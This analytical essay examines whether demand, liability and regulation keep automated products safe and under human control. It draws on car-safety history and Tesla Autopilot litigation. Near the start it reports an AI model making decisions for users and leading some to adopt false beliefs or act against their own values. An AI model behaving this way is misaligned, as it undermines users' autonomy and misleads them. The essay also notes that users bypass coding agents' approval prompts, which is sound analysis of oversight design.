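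People who regret letting an assistant decide for them could rate it lower, cancel their subscriptions or warn others. There is some evidence that they rate it lower. Sharma and colleagues found that approval was well below average in conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. These users had often sent a message that Claude wrote and then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". The low ratings are not surprising, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify these cases.

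Only about 2% of the 13,172 conversations in the December sample with moderate or severe potential to distort actions showed signs that the distortion had happened. The real share could be much higher, since a person who regrets a message a month later has little reason to reopen the conversation and report it. The developer would then never learn of the regret and would still count the original thumbs up.

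Suppose 85% of users approve of replies that decide for them and 80% approve of replies that leave the decision to them. For regret to cancel that five-point lead, five of every 100 users would have to come back and change a thumbs up to a thumbs down. If only one in ten users who regret the advice does so, half of all users would have to regret it for the ratings to be equal.

Users are even less likely to correct mistaken beliefs on their own. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, compared with 0.018% for distorted actions, and users rated those conversations above average. Most of them still held the belief, so they had nothing to regret when they rated the conversation.

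A company might take cancelled subscriptions more seriously than ratings, but they provide less information about the cause. Sales figures don't distinguish a user who left because they blame Claude for a breakup from one who found a cheaper assistant. Competitors would also gain little from offering better advice if new customers judged it by how it felt in the first week.

Developers could collect the missing information by asking users a few weeks later whether they still stand by a decision, and giving those answers more weight in training. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training methods that use long-term outcomes, and suggest assistants could check in with users periodically. This would capture more of users' regret, but it would still miss users who never discover the advice was wrong.

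## Whether safety features sold before the law required them

Car buyers, like users of chat assistants, usually judge a product before they know how well it protects them. Most drivers never have a serious crash, so they rarely find out whether a belt or an airbag would have saved them. Carmakers have still offered safety features since at least 1949, often long before any law required them. The people in the car, their families and their insurers bore most of the harm from going without these features, so if demand can sustain protection in any market, it should have done so in this one.

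### Ford's safety package

In September 1955, Ford launched its 1956 models with a set of safety features it called Lifeguard. Every car had stronger door latches, a mirror less likely to scatter glass, and a steering wheel designed to absorb the force of a crash. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $16 extra, or $25 with seat belts. According to Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% and set aside a third of it to promote safety.

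Ford promoted a safety package on its 1956 cars, but Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales that winter. In late January, Ford's managers told their publicists to go back to promoting styling and performance. The industry concluded that safety does not sell. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* calls the package "a miserable failure".

But some of the options sold well by the standards of the time. Ford compared their first-year sales with those of other new features:

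| Option | First year | Share of Ford buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | 11–14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

Ford's press office chose the comparisons, and Ronan gives two figures for belts. Even the lower one was more than the suppliers could handle, because they were used to supplying about 50 buckles a month and Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day.

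Ford's share of the US car market rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors (GM) stayed at 50.8%. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* adds that Ford kept the safety package for more than one year. It is hard to find evidence that the safety campaign did Ford much damage. The campaign may have helped Ford avoid a worse result, since Ford had hardly changed its cars' appearance that year and GM had restyled the Chevrolet, but these figures cannot show what Ford would have sold without it.

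The campaign also affected Ford's rivals. GM had said it would not offer seat belts, and its engineers publicly doubted that they worked, but by late autumn it was selling them as an option. No law required this brief race to the top. However, Ronan also relays the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's account that GM executives pressed Ford to stop because they thought talk of crashes would put people off driving. A company may therefore prefer to end such a race if it thinks advertising safety reduces sales for the whole industry.

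### Belts that people did not fasten

Seat belts often went unused even when cars had them. Nash, a smaller carmaker, put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. Federal rules made belts standard in new cars from 1968, but Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, still put their use at under 20% of car occupants.

Most belts took about two seconds to fasten, which added up to about half an hour a year for someone who made 1,000 trips annually. People also found belts uncomfortable, worried about stained clothes, and feared that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car. Ronan cites research finding that only 0.2% of cars in injury-causing accidents caught fire and 0.3% ended up in water.

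Low seat belt use weakens Ronan's claim that Ford's retreat delayed belts by ten years and caused 200,000 deaths. That figure multiplies the ten years by Ford's estimate that general adoption would save 20,000 lives a year. If only a fifth of people had worn the belts, the same calculation would still give about 40,000 deaths.

Publicity campaigns did little to change this. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) attributes most of the increase in belt use to state laws that required it and to police enforcement of those laws. Belt use rose from 11% of drivers in 1982 to 66% in 1993. In 2002 it was 80% in places where police could stop a driver just for being unbelted, and 69% in states where police needed another reason for the stop or where no belt law covered adults.

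Carmakers lobbied hard for the belt laws. A 1984 federal rule was going to make them install airbags or automatic belts, but it would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear ordinary belts. This gave the companies a reason to prefer laws that required drivers to buckle up over a rule that required changes to their cars. The laws did not cover enough people by the deadline, so the companies still had to install airbags or automatic belts.

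### The car that would not start

Before the state laws, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tried to enforce belt use through the car itself. From August 1973, it required new cars to have an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Earlier cars had only a buzzer and a light, which drivers shut off by tying a knot in the belt or buckling it behind them. The interlock prevented both tricks by checking that each person sat down before fastening the belt.

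The device increased belt use, at least for a while. A study in six metropolitan areas found that 59% of drivers wore belts in 1974 cars, compared with 28% in 1973 cars. In a study of 19 cities, the figures were 67% and 28%. Use then fell as owners disconnected the device. In a test with rental cars before the rule took effect, a third of drivers had said they would disconnect it in their own cars.

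The interlock had some avoidable faults. It did not let the driver idle the engine or move the car slowly without a belt, and NHTSA had introduced it with little testing. In *Screw Nader*, Bobit (October 1973) told managers of company car fleets that the interlock had brought the largest group of complaints since carmakers dropped the front vent window.

Buyers who disliked the interlock could not switch to a new car without one, so they complained to Congress. The House voted 339 to 49 against it. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* attributed the vote to the volume and vehemence of constituents' letters. Mother Jones (1977) instead credited the car lobby and reported claims by congressional staff that Ford had written the amendment. Both explanations may be partly right. Drivers were plainly angry, and the House version would also have stopped the government from requiring airbags, as carmakers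 wanted.

Congress banned the unpopular requirement in 1974, and NHTSA replaced it with a warning light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of people driving rental cars with the light and chime wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those with no reminder. NHTSA's own study concluded that the chime did not work. The weak standard was still in force thirty years later because the 1974 law also stopped NHTSA from requiring anything stronger.

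### Airbags that did not sell, and then did

An airbag works without any action by the driver, so it should have avoided these problems. GM offered one on some of its large cars for the 1974 to 1976 model years, at prices from $181 on a Buick to $300 on a Cadillac. It had planned to build a million cars with airbags in the first two years, but cut that plan to 150,000 and installed equipment to make 100,000 a year. In three years it made 10,321, about 3% of what the equipment could have produced.

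GM blamed a lack of demand. But its officials also acknowledged that it had failed to promote the airbags, according to *Passive Restraint Systems*, a 1982 paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. *The Wall Street Journal* accused GM and its dealers of discouraging sales, which *Invention & Technology* finds bizarre given how much GM had invested. Dealers later testified that they often had to discount cars with airbags or automatic belts by at least the price of the device. If so, many customers would not have paid anything extra for an airbag. *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System*, which used interviews with dealers and consumers, concluded that anyone selling airbags would first have to calm buyers' fears and doubts.

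Price alone does not explain the refusal. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) estimated that airbags for the whole front seat would cost a buyer $364 over a car's life, including extra fuel, and save $76 to $158 in insurance, for a net cost of $206 to $288. NHTSA also expected airbags to prevent between 4,410 and 8,960 deaths a year if every car had them. With about 120 million cars on the road, and assuming each lasts ten years, airbags would have saved one life for every 1,300 to 2,700 cars. Buyers would therefore have paid roughly $280,000 to $780,000 per life saved, without counting the injuries prevented.

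Later buyers were willing to pay much more than that for safety. *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner, 2015) estimated how much people would pay for airbags, based on used-car sales from the 1990s and early 2000s. The median buyer acted as if preventing one death was worth $9 million to $11 million. Inflation can't explain most of the difference from the earlier figure, though the estimates are imprecise. A sizable share of buyers still put a negative value on airbags, probably because they distrusted them.

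Low sales also kept prices high. NHTSA expected a driver's airbag to cost $220 if carmakers produced it in large numbers, but Ford charged $815 when it offered one as an option on two 1986 models. At the higher price, a carmaker that waited for demand before expanding production could wait a long time.

The threat of regulation affected carmakers' plans more than demand did. *Passive Restraint Systems* notes that carmakers offered to introduce airbags or automatic belts voluntarily only in response to proposed rules, and scaled back their plans when the government delayed or changed those rules. Liability also did little to encourage airbags. Eaton, a supplier that had worked on them since 1964, gave up in 1978, partly because it feared product-liability suits over the airbags themselves.

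The 1984 rule ended the deadlock by requiring a growing share of new cars, and eventually all of them, to protect front-seat occupants without any action on their part. Until the rule covered all new cars, a car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars towards a company's quota. Most companies nevertheless began with automatic belts, which added about $40 to the price of a car. In some cars, a motor pulled the shoulder belt into place, but the occupant had to fasten a separate lap belt, and many people did not.

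Buyers found these automatic belts awkward, and Chrysler saw a chance to attract them with airbags. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, had lobbied President Nixon against such rules in 1970. By 1990 he was advertising on television that all of Chrysler's cars had a driver's airbag as standard. Rivals rushed to replace their automatic belts, and by 1992 more than half of new cars had an airbag. Congress did not pass a law requiring airbags until 1991, and the requirement took effect in stages later in the decade.

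Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, conclude that carmakers offered airbags because consumers were willing to pay for them, and became more willing as they heard about real crashes from friends and the media. They thought the market generally worked efficiently. Consumer demand explains why airbags spread ahead of the 1991 law, but the 1984 rule had already changed the market. Buyers were choosing between an airbag and an annoying belt, whereas GM's customers in 1974 could choose an ordinary car. Many of the crashes people heard about also involved cars that had airbags because of the rule.

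Demand may also have come from the people who needed airbags least. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely than others to acquire airbags and antilock brakes. It found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, estimated that driver deaths in frontal crashes were about 24% lower in cars with airbags and belts than in cars with belts alone. Both findings could be true, since an airbag can protect people in a crash while making a crash slightly more likely.

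### Ratings, stability control and automatic braking

Early buyers of safety equipment had no good way to judge it. In 1956, the product-testing group Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belt, and 26 failed, including belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard offered as options. A driver could not have found the weak buckles without a crash, which made belts close to a credence good, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it.

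In 1979, NHTSA began publishing the results of crash tests at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legal standard required. It turned the results into star ratings in 1993, and the Insurance Institute soon added its own tests. Buyers could now compare how well cars protected them in a crash, and carmakers could support their safety claims with independent scores.

The tests also encouraged companies to focus on the kinds of crashes being tested. In 2012, the Institute introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their designs, and many soon earned the top score. In 2016, the Institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one would have earned the top rating. Some companies had strengthened only the side that the Institute rated. The Institute then started to rate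 the passenger's side too.

Both tests and the law helped electronic stability control spread. The system automatically brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. Mercedes introduced it on expensive cars in 1995. Two years later, the company's new small car, the A-Class, tipped over in a Swedish magazine's swerving test, and Mercedes made stability control standard on it. Research then found that the system prevented a large share of fatal single-vehicle crashes.

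By the 2006 model year, nearly 30% of new cars and light trucks in the US had electronic stability control, and carmakers planned to reach about 71% by 2011. NHTSA estimated that the system cost about $111 for a vehicle that already had antilock brakes. In 2007 it required the system on all new light vehicles by the 2012 model year. If carmakers had kept to their plans, most new vehicles would have had the system without the rule, which mattered most for the remaining 29% or so.

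In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the US market voluntarily promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that they would make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new passenger vehicles by September 2022. All of them eventually did. The system protects people in the car ahead as well as the buyer, so this is some evidence that companies will supply a feature that partly benefits others.

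However, the companies made the promise to their regulator, which could have written a rule instead, and the Institute was already rewarding the feature in its ratings. They also promised only modest performance. When NHTSA wrote a rule in 2024, it required that by 2029 cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in the dark. Competition and ratings had put the feature in nearly every car, but regulators still thought it needed to work much better.

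### Table saws

Rivals do not always copy a safety feature that works. Around 2000, the inventor Steve Gass demonstrated a table saw that detects contact with skin and stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second, so a finger that might have been cut off gets a nick instead. Gass tried to license the system to the large toolmakers, and when they declined, he and his partners founded SawStop and began selling their own saws in 2004.

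SawStop found customers for its safety feature, especially schools and professional workshops. But for years its saws cost well over $1,000, while a basic saw cost a few hundred dollars or less. After each stop, the owner had to replace the brake and usually the blade. The large companies kept selling ordinary saws, even though tens of thousands of Americans went to hospital with blade injuries each year.

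Liability did not quickly change that. In 2010, a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to a flooring installer whose hand was badly injured by a Ryobi saw without such a system, but the major brands did not convert their saws. Gass has said that companies feared a safer model would make their other saws look defective in court. If so, the threat of lawsuits gave them a reason not to innovate, as it had given Eaton.

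Patents make it hard to draw a general lesson about competition from this case. When Bosch launched a similar saw, SawStop enforced its patents, and the US International Trade Commission barred imports of the Bosch saw in 2017. Other companies may not have offered the feature because they disliked the royalty or feared a lawsuit from SawStop. The case shows that a safety feature can be effective and profitable for one seller without spreading to the cheap products that injure many people.

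### Silent protection and effort

The features differ in what they ask of the user, and this often mattered more than how well they worked:

| Feature | What the user has to do | Who mainly bears the harm without it | What did most to spread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded dashboard | Nothing | People in the car | Demand, at first |
| Seat belt | Fasten it on every trip | People in the car | Law |
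| Ignition interlock | Fasten the belt before starting | People in the car | Law, until Congress banned the requirement |
| Airbag | Nothing | People in the car | Law, then demand |
| Stability control | Nothing | Mostly people in the car | Demand and test results, then law |
| Automatic braking | Nothing, except put up with false alarms | People in both cars, and pedestrians | Ratings and a promise to regulators |
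| Skin-sensing saw | Replace the brake after it stops | The person using the saw | Demand, for one seller |

Ford's 1956 options allow an unusually direct comparison, because the same customers saw padding and seat belts in the same showrooms. Padding, which protected people without any effort on their part, sold to 45% of buyers. At most 14% bought belts, even though they added only $9 to the price of the padding (Ronan elsewhere puts a pair at about $30 installed). The shortage of buckles and myths about belts explain some of the gap, so the effort of fastening them was not the only difference.

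A safety feature that takes effort to use can protect its users better than an automatic one but save fewer lives overall, because fewer people use it. NHTSA estimated in 1984 that a lap and shoulder belt cut a wearer's risk of death by 40–50%, and an airbag alone by 20–40%. The two together protect people best. If one person in eight wears a belt, belts prevent only about 5–6% of deaths among all occupants. At the midpoints of NHTSA's ranges, belts save more lives than airbags only once two-thirds of people wear them. US drivers reached that level in about 1993, after years of belt laws.

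Permission prompts resemble seat belts, and a coding agent that cannot continue until its user clicks "approve" resembles the interlock. Users of Claude Code and Codex found ways around the prompts, much as drivers got around the interlock in 1974. Automated review and sandboxes are more like airbags, because they work without the user's attention. The history of car safety suggests that these features will fare better than prompts in a competitive market, though GM's airbags and the table saws show that even automatic protection may fail to sell when it is expensive or buyers distrust it.

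Seat belts are an imperfect comparison for approval prompts, because a belt protects a bored driver as well as a careful one, while a prompt works less well when the user is bored. Automated review can stop a dangerous command, but it does not give the user a say in the agent's plans, which is one purpose of prompts. Belt laws also worked because police could see whether a driver was wearing a belt, whereas nobody can easily see whether a clerk has read an invoice.

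## Whether liability keeps drivers in control of automated cars

If liability can keep the users of automated products in effective control, cars should provide some of the clearest evidence. Many cars now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves but require the driver to supervise, and people have died when neither the driver nor the car reacted. Courts, regulators and insurers have had years to decide who should pay. A driver's attention is also easier to verify than a clerk's, because a camera in the car can check whether the driver is watching the road.

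### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Take over when asked |
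| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, and can stop safely without help | Nothing while the system is driving |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

The levels describe engineering and have no legal force. They also depend on how the maker intends people to use the system, so a car that can cross a city without help is still Level 2 if its maker tells the driver to supervise.

Responsibility usually moves from the driver to the maker between Level 2 and Level 3. *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*, in auto motor und sport, explains that a Level 2 driver is responsible for the journey and has to monitor it constantly, while a Level 3 driver can watch a film because responsibility passes to the technology. S&P Global writes that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above. This is a simplification, since in Germany the owner's insurer still pays the victim first.

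### Two companies that let drivers look away

Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to meet the international requirements for Level 3, in December 2021, and it began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The system at first worked only in heavy traffic at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), a limit Mercedes later raised to 95 km/h. Fortune (2024) gives the European price as €5,000 to €7,000 for three years.

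American customers paid $2,500 a year for Drive Pilot. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the system worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, during the day, in good weather and where the lane markings were readable.

News emerged in January 2026 that the updated S-Class, Mercedes's flagship sedan, would not offer Drive Pilot. Mercedes chose instead to develop MB.Drive Assist Pro, a Level 2 system that can change lanes, turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights in cities, but that the driver must supervise. Leichsenring, in *Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro*, reports that it is due to launch in Germany and the US in the first half of 2027.

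BMW made a similar choice when it stopped selling its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, in mid-2026. It had sold the system since 2024, only for the 7 Series and only for use in Germany. Personal Pilot L3 cost €5,110 and worked at up to 60 km/h, but not in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). BMW's newer Level 2 system costs €1,450 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h, as long as they keep watching the road.

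The companies gave commercial and technical reasons for these decisions. A Mercedes spokesman said that Drive Pilot offered customers little benefit. Mercedes also blamed lukewarm demand and high production costs, and WardsAuto cites the difficulty of certifying a Level 3 system state by state in the US. *auto motor und sport* reports that the old computer could not handle speeds above 95 km/h. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that too few people wanted the system for it to be profitable. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW is still developing the technology.

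None of these reasons is liability, but S&P Global infers that liability mattered and lists it with development costs and regulation as a main cause of the shift to Level 2. Part of the cost comes from taking over responsibility for safety, because a car whose driver is not watching needs backup steering, brakes and power, but a careful company would need those backups even if nobody could sue it.

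Weak demand could explain the decision even if liability played no part. A commuter who spent 20 minutes in suitable traffic on 230 days a year would use Drive Pilot for about 77 hours, so the American subscription would cost $33 for each hour of looking away from the road. If liability insurance costs 6 cents a mile (an assumption for illustration) and the traffic moves at 25 mph, covering ordinary crashes during those hours would cost about $115 a year, or less than 5% of the subscription.

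A rare, very large award could matter much more to a product with few customers. In 2025, a jury awarded $243 million over a crash involving a Tesla, as much as 97,000 Drive Pilot customers would pay in a year. Liability may therefore have made a weak business look worse, but the companies' own explanation is enough without it.

Neither company has given up on Level 3. Mercedes is working on a version for speeds up to 130 km/h, and its chief executive expects the technology to return in two to three years. However, Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reports that Mercedes's technology chief intends to focus on Level 4, which he does not expect in its production cars until after 2030.

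### Automation that leaves the driver responsible

A company that improves a Level 2 system can sell nearly all the convenience of automation while the driver remains legally in charge. S&P Global points out that the US never formally banned hands-free driving, so companies such as Tesla could offer it and leave liability with the driver. Tesla calls its most advanced system Full Self-Driving (FSD), but the version it sells to the public is Level 2. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla has argued in court and to regulators that it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

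Tesla's advertising has not always matched that position. One commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and the car was driving itself. Parts of the commercial were staged, and a Tesla crashed during filming, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

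Liability may also affect where a company lets its system run. Drive Pilot would not start outside approved roads and conditions. In the manual for a 2019 car, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them turn it on elsewhere. This difference is consistent with companies being more careful when they are liable. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of liability, because international rules for Level 3 originally set the 60 km/h limit, and US regulators imposed no equivalent limit on Autopilot.

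### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system's reputation and the company behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to fly by hand when the autopilot disconnected.

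An automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 while the employee supervising it was streaming a television show on her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention, but also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its test drivers. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had the means to stop the car, but Uber had assigned her to monitor a system that rarely required intervention, and had done little to make sure she paid attention.

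The idea does not excuse a driver who takes control and causes a crash, because that driver is not taking the blame for the software. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports on a crash in which the driver had overridden the system.

Drivers who never took control are harder to judge, because people supervise badly when a system seldom fails. In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people noticed far fewer failures of an automated system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. In a small study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers whose car could steer itself within its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as they were at the start.

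Inattention can cancel out the benefit of better software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, so the car crashes once every 100,000 miles. An improved version makes such a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches only 80%. The car now crashes once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before. A company could therefore make its software ten times more reliable and the car less safe. If mistakes instead became a hundred times rarer than at first, the same relaxed driver would crash only once every 500,000 miles.

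American regulators found evidence of poor supervision when they examined 956 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), about half were unrelated or lacked enough data. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or to hit less hard | 211 |
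| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |
| The car left the road in slippery conditions | 145 |

Foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged confidence in the car without doing enough to keep drivers attentive. The figures do not show whether cars using Autopilot crashed more often than others, because they do not include distance driven. The second group still matters to the question of control because those drivers regained full control of the car without meaning to, and some may not have known they had it.

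### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator, raising the speed from Autopilot's limit of 45 mph to 62 mph, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

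McGee admitted that he had not been looking and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. He could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or for about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He knew that stopping at signs was his job but testified that he had expected the car to avoid a collision. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe but gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was 150 feet away. At that speed, a car needs roughly that distance to stop even if the driver is already braking, so McGee regained control when it was almost useless to him.

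The car's records showed that McGee was habitually inattentive. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings. The court's order calls these lockouts "strikeouts". He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. Drivers who knotted their seat belts to silence a buzzer also got around a system meant to protect them, but in McGee's case other people were hurt.

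Judge Beth Bloom let a jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. Bloom reasoned that McGee's admission did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay $43 million in compensation, its share of about $130 million in losses, plus $200 million in punitive damages. According to Fintool, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. McGee had settled a separate case with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

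The case was unusual because the victims, Benavides Leon and Angulo, had never agreed to use Autopilot. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the plaintiff in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides Leon and Angulo had no way to choose a car with better driver monitoring, so their protection had to come from liability rather than customer demand.

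The award is not yet final. Judge Bloom upheld it in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In September, the plaintiffs defended the verdict, arguing that the driver, McGee, had been misled about Autopilot's safety. On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee had been reckless (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

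The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations support Tesla's appeal in *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The brief lists the three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The groups argue that these features were not customary in 2019, that braking for obstacles outside the lane could cause other crashes, and that a company punished for adding one safety technology without adding more will stop adding any.

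The last point is a serious objection, because fear of lawsuits had already discouraged an airbag supplier, but it is less convincing for the first two features. General Motors had been selling its Super Cruise system since 2017 with a camera that monitored the driver's face and a map that limited hands-free driving to suitable highways. The features were uncommon in 2019, but a competitor had shown that they were practical. They might still not have saved Benavides Leon, because McGee could have dropped his phone in any car, and the plaintiffs' own experts accepted this.

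Punitive damages greatly change Tesla's incentives. Without them, Tesla would pay only its 33% share of the harm, even if every victim sued and won. With the punitive award in the Benavides case, it would pay nearly 1.9 times the harm, so it would bear the full cost on average if it lost slightly more than half of similar cases. It probably loses far fewer, since Fortune (2025) reports that suits over Tesla crashes often end in dismissal or settlement. Tesla's financial filings describe the amount set aside for the Benavides case as immaterial.

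Lawmakers could also reduce this pressure. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that a Florida Senate bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in March 2026. It also reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The cut would reduce the total to about $172 million, still more than the victims' full losses.

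### Watching the driver

At the time of the Benavides crash, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which shows that a driver has a hand on the wheel but not that they are looking ahead. Tesla began using a cabin camera to monitor drivers in 2021. In December 2023, after NHTSA presented its findings, the company recalled about two million cars to add more prominent warnings and suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but opened another into whether the changes had worked.

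Regulators therefore probably did more than the courts to strengthen Tesla's monitoring, since the recall came well before the Benavides verdict. The threat of lawsuits may have contributed, but it had not led Tesla to prevent McGee from restarting Autopilot after 23 strikeouts.

Tesla has since relaxed its monitoring in some ways. In 2024, it began to drop the reminders to hold the wheel when the camera could see that the driver was watching the road. That may improve control, because the camera checks attention more directly. But in December 2025, four months after the verdict, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that a new version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every US state bans texting while driving. A driver who texted would remain legally in charge of the car, but the system would no longer require their attention, so their control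 would be purely formal.

Problems with supervision have continued. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a House Democrat asked NHTSA in September to deal with misuse of Autopilot and FSD. Even attentive drivers need a warning when fog or glare blinds FSD's cameras, and the agency is investigating whether that warning comes quickly enough. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the agency found crashes in which it came too late.

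Other companies monitor drivers closely without accepting responsibility for the driving. BMW's Level 2 system can stop at a red light and move off on green, but only when its camera detects that the driver is paying attention. International rules for such systems, which apply in Europe but not the US, allow hands-free motorway driving only if the car constantly monitors the driver. BMW's design may therefore result more from regulation than from competition or the fear of lawsuits.

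### What insurers reward

An insurer could give drivers a reason to stay attentive by charging less for miles in which they watch the road. In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade announced a discount of about 50% per mile for driving with Tesla's FSD switched on. The discount itself gives drivers a reason to use FSD, but not to supervise it. At a normal rate of 6 cents a mile, a person who drove 10,000 miles a year with FSD would save about $300 whether they watched the road closely or barely, unless the insurer also adjusted the price for attention.

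The discount is some evidence that drivers and FSD together have fewer or cheaper crashes, because Lemonade loses money if they don't. But a new insurer may accept losses to attract customers. The total cost of crashes could also fall while drivers get worse at catching the remaining failures, as with the software whose mistakes became a hundred times rarer.

Not all insurers gain from moving liability to carmakers. One group that joined the Chamber of Commerce's brief for Tesla represents insurers with nearly 63% of the American property and casualty market. A company that insures drivers would save money if Tesla paid more of their claims, but many of these insurers also cover businesses against lawsuits.

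### Germany and the United Kingdom

Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers to turn their attention away from the road while a Level 3 system drives. A driver using Drive Pilot could write emails or read the news (Fortune, 2021). The driver must take over promptly when the system signals them to, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer drive safely. The car must record when control passes between the driver and the system, so a court can find out which was driving.

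In Germany, the car's registered keeper remains strictly liable to the victim, and the keeper's insurer normally pays. The insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. So a Level 3 manufacturer does not automatically pay for every crash, and its incentive to prevent them depends partly on whether insurers pursue it. The driver's duty to notice obvious problems could also create a moral crumple zone, where the driver is blamed for the system's failure, because what seems obvious after a crash may not have been obvious to a driver reading email.

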